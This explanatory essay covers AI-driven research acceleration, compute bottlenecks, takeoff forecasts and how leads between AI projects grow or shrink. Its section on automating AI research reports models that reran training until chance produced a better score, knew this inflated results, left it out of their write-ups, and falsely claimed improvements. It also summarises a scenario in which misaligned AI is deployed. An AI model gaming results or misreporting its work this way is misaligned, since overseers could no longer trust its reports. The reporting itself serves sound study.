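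The published estimates are very uncertain. The research group Epoch AI gives values from 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI. Forethought relies on an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, a fairly gentle acceleration. At 3.6 it takes 61% as long, and at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long. So the range includes both a very rapid explosion and a loop that dies out almost immediately.

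The returns look better for hardware. Historically, computing power per dollar has doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research inputs. AI would increase only the thinking that goes into chip research, and chips are now closer to physical limits, but Forethought still expects r to be above 1. It gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating on its own. For chip production, it argues that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so r is about 1 even before the robots improve. Scarce raw materials could lower r. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of accelerating on its own.

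It is hard to estimate r for software from history because companies were adding chips as well as researchers, and some of the progress may have come from the chips. Some software improvements also depend on scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an algorithm that worked well for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, might work badly for the much larger GPT-4. Better data counts as software too, but generating it with AI takes computing power.

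Other improvements need much less hardware. Epoch estimates that certain post-training methods improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would, and a company can add some of them to an existing model within days. These methods are an obvious place for the software loop to start, though Forethought expects their returns to diminish eventually.

### Waiting for chips

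AI research relies on experiments, which need computing power. If a company has a fixed number of chips, extra AI researchers may have to wait to use them. They can use the chips more carefully at first, but as the easy ideas run out, each new discovery will probably take more experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a formula that economists use for combining labour and capital:

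pace of software progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is the labour of human and AI researchers, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, no amount of labour can raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

| ρ | Maximum pace with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
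| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion could end early. With that figure, a company with unlimited superintelligent researchers could improve its software at most six times as fast as it does now, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

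Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would increase labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster thinkers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. If that's right, ordinary human talent would be enough to reach the manufacturing ceiling, so that ceiling looks too low for AI research.

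When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the software loop increases both of the inputs it needs. This gain would be smaller if the useful experiments were those close in size to the largest training runs, because these grow along with the models. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for the past ten years, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen, and Forethought sees no resulting slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is decent evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. It's weaker evidence about a company with no new chips, because total computing power was growing quickly throughout those years.

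Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the bottleneck directly. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how each company changed its mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution σ, is above 1 when labour can readily replace computing power and below 1 when it can't. (It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so σ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.)

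Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that compute would not hold back a software explosion. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The true value can't be negative, so the estimate is effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper over the decade, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

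The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

Their paper also shows how much depends on σ. In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

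where F is research effort, a combination of computing power and labour. The exponent φ describes how existing progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. Once AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to A. Progress on a fixed stock of chips then becomes explosive under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must be greater than 1. This is the same as saying that r, which equals λ/(1 − φ), is greater than 1.
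- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be greater than 1, where γ is the share of research effort that comes from computing power.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is implausible, because it would let human researchers cause an explosion without any help from AI. The middle condition is demanding too. If computing power's share is 45%, doubling labour alone has only 55% of the effect of doubling everything, so r for all inputs together has to be above about 1.8. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 refers to thinking alone, so it doesn't need this adjustment.)

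Forethought's note on the bottleneck concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of chips would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That probability is the author's judgment, not a result of the formula.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because no number of AI researchers can build on a new model until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make training more efficient, so a company could shorten its training runs as its software improves. It would have to use some of the efficiency gains to train faster instead of training larger models.

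### Whether the software loop is running

AI can't yet run the software loop by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a method people had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

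Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Neither explained this properly in its write-up, so people would have to check everything such a model produced.

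Newer models did better but had probably seen the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to recreate it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so carrying out a research idea is still difficult for AI even when it doesn't have to come up with one.

The test covers a single, hard problem. Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same chips and instructions would presumably fail to match it too. The result may also go out of date quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for this kind of work are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

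AI can greatly speed up research before it can do a whole project alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

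METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't examine the reasons, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Chips may already be limiting the gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Capability also depends on the computing power used for training, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers and experimental computing power matter equally to software, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten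 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. If these figures are about right, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less of the credit for the company's faster progress. When researchers can try more ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, but quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast. Counting the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

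On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic's speedup is weaker evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware than for a loop in which a company automates its research and buys more chips at the same time. That loop would favour companies that can afford both.

### Who gains from each loop

Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever has the most AI chips and the best algorithms when it begins. Most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading developers are in the United States. If the explosion is large enough, a single company could end up far ahead of everyone else.

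The first company to automate AI research wouldn't necessarily benefit most. In the formula with a ceiling, the maximum pace is proportional to K, so a company with a third of its rival's chips has a third of its rival's maximum pace, even with unlimited AI researchers. The compute bottleneck makes a software explosion slower, but it also makes owning chips more important. If labour can easily replace experiments, a company with better ideas and fewer chips has more of a chance, though it still needs chips to run its AI researchers.

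The evidence from 2026 fits Forethought's prediction about the country better than its warning about a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up its research too, though unevenly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model on its own from a fairly vague prompt. So at least two American companies have parts of the software loop running. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could copy some of its gains if they knew how it made them.

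An AI-technology explosion would give more influence to the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. An American AI company could design a much better chip and still need a factory in Taiwan or a machine from the Netherlands to make it. Forethought describes this influence as indirect, which seems right, because a supplier can slow the leading AI company down by refusing to sell but doesn't gain a leading AI of its own by doing so. If the supplier sells the better chips to everyone, several AI companies advance together. The chip technology loop is therefore likely to be less local than the software loop, unless governments or suppliers restrict who can buy.

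The prediction about a full-stack explosion is more speculative. Forethought names China and Saudi Arabia as examples of countries that could expand their industry quickly because they have strong industrial bases and permissive rules, and it suggests that authoritarian countries might generally have this advantage over democracies. It doesn't test the claim against figures for construction or energy. The two examples also differ considerably, since China has an enormous manufacturing sector, while Saudi Arabia has plenty of energy and money but manufactures much less.

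Permissive rules help a country build factories, but they don't provide the expertise to make advanced chips. A full-stack explosion needs that expertise and good AI software, so a country that is good at building would have to develop both or get them from someone else. There is a fairly good case that China and the Gulf states would be heavily involved, and a weaker one that they would lead.

Which actors are favoured depends largely on how far the software loop goes before the slower ones begin. In what Forethought calls the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. The full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, and countries with strong industry have years to build factories before it becomes very fast. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows. An American company might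 lead at that point, but further progress would depend on chips and factories, so other countries would have a chance to catch up.

In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI helps people design and build chip factories much faster, so the industrial stage begins before the software stage has noticeably slowed. The software leader would then have far better AI than any country with more factories. Those countries would still have bargaining power because they would control the land, energy and machinery that the leader needed, but they might depend on the leader's AI to make the best use of these resources.

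## How self-improvement turns a lag into a gap

How far a leading AI project gets ahead depends on how its growth changes over time, as well as on the size of its head start. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed lag, τ. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, then the follower's is C(t − τ), and:

gap = C(t) ÷ C(t − τ)

The gap is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last τ. Under exponential growth this factor stays constant, at 1.4 in the earlier example of a three-month lag and a six-month doubling time.

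The result is different if growth speeds up. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, in which capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the leader's curve would become infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. The follower's capability is proportional to 1/(T − t + τ), so:

gap = 1 + τ/(T − t)

With a lag of three months, this gives:

| Time left before T | Time the leader's next doubling takes | Gap |
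|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.25 |
| 0.1 years (about 5 weeks) | 18 days | 3.5 |
| 0.01 years (under 4 days) | Less than 2 days | 26 |

Halving the doubling time at every step is an extreme case. The returns parameter r, which determines whether the software loop speeds up or dies out, allows for milder ones. The next table uses the earlier examples of r = 2 and r = 0.5 and adds r = 1 (exponential growth). In each case, the first doubling takes six months and the follower is again three months behind.

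| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gap after the first doubling | Gap after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.46 | 3.34 |
| 1 | The same | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.33 | 1.02 |

A fixed lag turns into a widening gap only if growth accelerates. If r is below 1, a rival can still nearly catch up with the first company to automate all of its research.

The follower gets AI as good as the leader's three months later, and will probably make the next step about as quickly as the leader did, which would keep the lag at three months. But the lag might change. If the follower has fewer chips, it will take longer over each step and fall further behind. If both projects keep adding chips at the same rate, the follower will have more chips at each step than the leader had at that step, which shortens the lag. The follower can also shorten the lag by copying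 the leader.

### What a ceiling changes

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the curve has to flatten eventually. Suppose the ceiling is 100 times the leader's capability a year before T. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader reaches it about four days before T, when it is 26 times as capable as the follower. The leader then stops improving while the follower catches up. The gap falls to a factor of 13 after about seven weeks and disappears after three months.

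A higher ceiling makes the peak gap much larger but doesn't make the lead last longer. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level instead of 100, the gap peaks at about 2,500, but the follower still arrives three months after the leader.

The outcome therefore depends on what the leader does before the follower reaches the ceiling. The leader could sabotage the follower's data centres, persuade a government to shut rivals down, or develop weapons that nobody else can defend against. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a project with a seven-day lead restricts its rivals, depends on a step like this. If the leader only serves customers during that time, the two projects end up equal. Slow plans don't help much either. A leader that relies on building more chip factories than its rival will probably still be building them when the rival reaches the ceiling, unless its AI can speed up construction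 enormously.

### A short lag in a gradual takeoff

A short lag could also be decisive without hyperbolic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2019 in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a reply to people who think gradual progress will keep power spread out. He accepted their view that the future will be something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, a picture he took from Paul Christiano.

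Kokotajlo's argument has three steps:

- Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 appearing in 1910.
- If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of thirty years shrinks to between three years and about four months.
- One AI project could plausibly be that far ahead of the others.

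He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world in this way at 30% or more.

On this argument, a leader with better technology could prevail even if everyone else together produced more. Germany's economy in 1939 was much smaller than the world economy of 1910, but its tanks and aircraft were far better than anything the armies of 1910 had. This also partly answers the objection that weaker parties would form a coalition, because the comparison is already between one country and the whole world.

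The third step is weaker. During the Industrial Revolution, no country was thirty years ahead of the next strongest, and a few great powers kept one another in check. If AI speeds up imitation as much as invention, the lags between projects should shrink in proportion, and a leader would be no further ahead in relative terms than Britain was. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if leads of several months persist as research becomes much faster. That could happen if followers are waiting for something AI can't speed up much, such as a delivery of chips. It is less likely if research is their main delay, since they will soon have AI to do it.

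Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. His more recent forecasts still involve very fast progress, but in December 2025 he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he doesn't expect any one company to have as large a lead as the front-runner in *AI 2027*, the project's best-known scenario.

### The AI Futures Model

Both arguments depend on how fast the leader's progress becomes. The AI Futures Model tries to estimate this in three stages, each of which ends with a milestone:

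- **Automated Coder.** The AI Futures Project defines this as AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff while using 5% of its computing power. The December 2025 version of the model estimates its arrival mainly from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. It adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and staff, and for the help that AI already gives researchers.
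- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** This AI can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people to do its research.
- **Superintelligence.** The best humans are better than the median professional at any given task. Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice that margin, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Before this comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts.

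The second and third stages depend heavily on *research taste*, the ability to set research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when a shortage of chips limits research. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimates that a top researcher's experiments are about four times as valuable as a median researcher's.

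With Lifland's median parameters, once AI does all the research in the model, taste doesn't improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

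If the follower's lag stays fixed, taste alone would therefore widen the ratio between the two projects' research speedups in somewhat over a third of the simulations and narrow it in the rest. The full model also includes growing computing power, which makes takeoff faster, and a limit on intelligence, which eventually stops it.

Lifland's December 2025 forecasts for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence were:

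| Duration | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Automating these could make a considerable difference over three years. Companies with huge numbers of AI researchers might also switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

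Even so, Lifland gave a 40% chance that takeoff would last three years or more. A follower six months behind would then be in takeoff alongside the leader for most of that time. If takeoff lasted nine months, the follower would be only three months into its own takeoff when the leader finished.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected.

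*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August revision, which added two ways to predict when coding will be automated, one by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The model also now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which matters more for unevenness. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead, whose forecasts the project published for the first time, set a six-month minimum on a quarter of his simulated takeoffs to allow for other delays the model might have missed.

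METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

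The dates concern when takeoff will happen and don't directly show how long it will last. But if the project is right about both milestones, there is a substantial chance that the two will be only months apart. A lag of a few months between companies would then matter a great deal.

These numbers call for caution. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations as well as the full model, and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been so wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

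In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. People who expect a slow takeoff often think this step requires data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied how quickly one company improves its AI, so its findings can't show whether they are right.

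Tadepalli's objection also matters for who gets ahead. If the step is slow, the leading company could spend a long time with superhuman AI researchers but without superhuman engineers, strategists or weapons designers. Its rivals could automate their own research in the meantime.

### A model with only one project in it

The AI Futures Model follows a single leading project, so it can estimate how fast the leader moves but not how far ahead of its rivals it is. The same forecast is compatible with a rival two weeks or two years behind.

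The calculation above represents the follower by shifting the leader's curve to the right, which leaves out how the two projects affect each other. A follower can steal from the leader or hire its staff, and the leader can learn from what the follower publishes. They compete for the same chips, and each may take more risks because it fears the other.

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the models of the fictional Chinese company DeepCent are about six months behind those of its American rival, OpenBrain, in 2026. China brings its AI companies together and, in early 2027, steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's best models. By the autumn DeepCent is only about two months behind.

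By then, OpenBrain's AI is making as much algorithmic progress each week as humans used to make in a year. Two months at that pace would equal more than eight years of human progress, though the actual gap is smaller because OpenBrain has only just reached this pace. DeepCent has cut its lag by two-thirds, but OpenBrain's lead in capability has grown.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is misaligned but keeps going, partly for fear of losing its lead. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to build a safer system. It can do this without losing its lead because the US government has given it most of its American rivals' chips. DeepCent doesn't overtake OpenBrain in either ending.

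The two-sided race is an assumption of the story, not the result of a model. Some of its details have held up fairly well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the six-month lag to be basically right, though one index of capability puts it at about four months, and still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. But the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. Kokotajlo also has doubts about OpenBrain's lead. If several American companies are weeks apart, giving one of them the others' chips would be a much bigger political step than in the story.

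In November, Lifland and colleagues warned that China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and maybe the finished model, if an American company built one soon. Such theft would make a fixed lag a poor assumption just when the lag matters most. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends closing the lags on purpose. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

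### Adding a follower country

Two economic models from November 2026, both by Li Gan, begin with the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff and add rivals to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a leading country and a follower country six months behind. Capability runs from 0 for an Automated Coder to 1 for top-expert-dominating AI. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

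The second term represents knowledge leaking from the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month, so the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month without doing any research of its own. Leaks provide 81% of its progress at the start. At the same date and level of capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is what a country with 1.7% of the leader's computing power would achieve.

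Gan didn't measure any of these figures. They come from fitting the model to two judgments by the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. The second number is larger because leaks dry up as the follower gets close and has less left to learn. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and G is the gap when the leader stops, the time it needs to catch up is:

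catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

The estimated share of the follower's initial progress that comes from leaks is quite sensitive to the initial lag. With a twelve-month catch-up time, this simpler formula puts that share at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

When neither country slows down, the lag and the gap move in opposite directions. Working Gan's equations forward gives roughly the following results, with the gap measured as a difference on Gan's index, not a ratio.

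| Follower | Lag at the start | Gap at the start | Lag when the leader finishes | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on leaks | 6 months | 0.06 | 5 months | 0.65 |
| Has the leader's computing power and no leaks | 6 months | 0.06 | 2 months | 0.39 |

The equally equipped follower cuts its lag by about two-thirds, because computing power keeps growing and the follower reaches each capability level with more of it than the leader had at that level. Yet the capability gap between the two countries ends more than six times as large as it started. Progress is so fast in the last few months that even a two-month lag amounts to over a third of the distance from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

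Gan mainly asks how long the leader can safely pause. If it stops completely at the start of takeoff, the follower catches up after twelve months. But the follower struggles to stay ahead, because the leader then has nothing left to leak to it and it must rely on its own weak research. The leader never loses its lead if it uses at least about 0.86% of its computing power for research, compared with 50% at full speed. Even if the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it, the leader still reaches the end of takeoff first, in month 39.6.

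That resilience depends on the follower having few chips. A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months, even without leaks. The leader's safety margin also shrinks during a pause that both countries observe. Their capabilities stay the same, but their data centres keep growing, so either could advance faster if it broke the agreement. The follower would need twelve months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 if it started after a year, and 5.7 after two years.

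The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. Most of the slowing happens late in takeoff, when the AI is most dangerous. Under this rule, the leader's smallest margin is 1.5 months of catch-up time, compared with 9.9 months if it never slows down. The rule is meant to make the leader safer, but it lets the follower nearly catch up when both have very capable AI.

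The model also gives a rough idea of what would protect a lead. Halving the rate of leaks, which is roughly what better security would do, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which is closer to the effect of export controls on chips, raises it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be to achieve, so the figures can't show which policy is better.

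### Adding rival companies

The second model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), covers three identical companies in one country. Each has the same computing power and decides how much of it to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

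A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit but bears only a third of the loss from the extra danger. All three companies therefore race, spending half of their computing power on research and finishing takeoff in 18 months. If they could agree on a common rule, they would spend 0.06% and take 69 months. The 18-month figure is an input, because Gan chose the strength of competition to produce it. The estimated slowdown under a common rule does come from the model, but it depends on assumptions about risk that nobody can check yet.

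Adding competing companies speeds up Gan's takeoff, which lasts nearly 28 months with two companies and less than 15 with four or five. The companies all finish together, so this is a counterexample to the idea that a fast takeoff must be local.

If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and the reason to race would disappear. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real open-source releases are delayed and companies keep some work private.

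Because the companies are identical, the model can't predict which one will lead, but it can estimate how much a head start helps. A company with a head start of h months over a rival is e^(0.075h) times as likely as the rival to win the prize. A one-year lead over two equal rivals gives a company a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. A three-month lead gives it only 39%.

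That is a fairly small reward for a lead that could leave a company several times as capable as its rivals if progress is accelerating. The formula gives every month of lead the same value, whether progress is slow or extremely fast. Gan chose the 0.075 to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The formula may be reasonable for a market in which customers can switch to a better model next quarter, but it would badly understate the value of a lead that the winner could use to stop everyone else from finishing.

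## How followers catch up, and how far behind they are now

In Gan's two-country model, the follower gets most of its early progress from knowledge that leaks from the leading country. The model uses one number for all these leaks, but real followers learn from leaders in several ways, some much more useful than others. Someone who steals a finished AI model gets the product of years of work but may not know how to build the next one. A company that works out the leader's methods for itself takes longer, but it can then build on them.

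| Channel | What the follower gets | What it needs | Whether it can overtake this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The leader's ideas, and possibly better ones | Good researchers, and chips for experiments | Yes |
| Publications and staff moves | Ideas, and knowledge of what works | Researchers who can apply them, and chips to train a new model | Only if it adds ideas of its own |
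| Distillation | Some of the skills of the leader's model | A large number of the model's outputs | No |
| Theft of a model | Everything the model can do | Skilled hackers, and chips to run the model | Only if it then improves the model faster than the leader does |
| Buying access | Work done by the leader's model | Money, permission, and chips for experiments | Possibly |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether the first three channels could make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If both sides adopt a method that halves the cost of training, the leader still has over ten times the computing budget. To close the gap, a follower needs something that helps it much more than it helps the leader.

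### Discovering and copying ideas

A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory its models use and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that takes less compute. A small developer can also take more risks on unusual ideas, because a failed training run costs a leader many times more.

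But chips also help people find ideas. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not for training the models they release. Some ideas, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also save more computing power at larger scale. The leaders also pay early-career researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay them about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore expects that companies with few chips will, if anything, innovate more slowly than the leaders. Independent discovery is the most reliable way to overtake the leaders, but the followers who most need to make their own discoveries are badly placed to do so.

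Copying is easier than discovery, partly because the follower already knows that the idea works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own reasoning models within months. Some needed much less computing power. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 is 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

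A company that copies models after their release trails the leader by at least the time it takes to train one. If training takes three months, a company that learned every detail of a new model on its release day could match it three months later at best, and the leader would have made further progress by then. Researchers who change jobs can shorten this delay, because they may know about a method before their old employer releases anything that uses it.

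Leaders also learn from followers. They read followers' papers and can inspect any model that followers publish, and researchers move from small organisations to large ones as well as the reverse. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

### Distillation

Distillation favours followers, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. It transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where random guessing would score about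 25%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training for a broad range of skills several times cheaper, but probably not ten times. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size using a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one part of its training and may not account for all of the improvement.

The follower doesn't need an enormous number of outputs. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a distilled model doesn't normally surpass its teacher in every area. To get further, the follower has to do its own training, and good reasoning in many settings seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning.

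Leaders can also make distillation harder. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users so that rivals can't train on it, and any company can refuse to sell its best model.

### Stealing a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing weights. On a widely used five-level scale of security, experts generally put the companies at level two or three. Only level five would stop a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority, and no company could reach that level with a few months of quick fixes.

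Stealing a model's weights lets the thief match that model at once, but further progress depends on the thief's own abilities. Weights don't come with the training data, the code that produced them, or the experience of the people who built the model. If the leader's capability doubles every two months and the thief can't improve what it stole, the leader will be eight times as capable as the thief after six months. A thief with good researchers and plenty of chips could do much better, especially if the stolen model is good at AI research.

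### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Self-improving AI might not lock in the leader's advantage the way some people expect, because a rival could use the leader's model for its own research. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If OpenAI sells access to GPT-8, a rival can use it to build the equivalent of GPT-9. The rival is then ahead, and it has spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The leader's current ability doesn't limit how far the rival can go, because the rival is using GPT-8 to do research, not just training a model on its outputs as in distillation.

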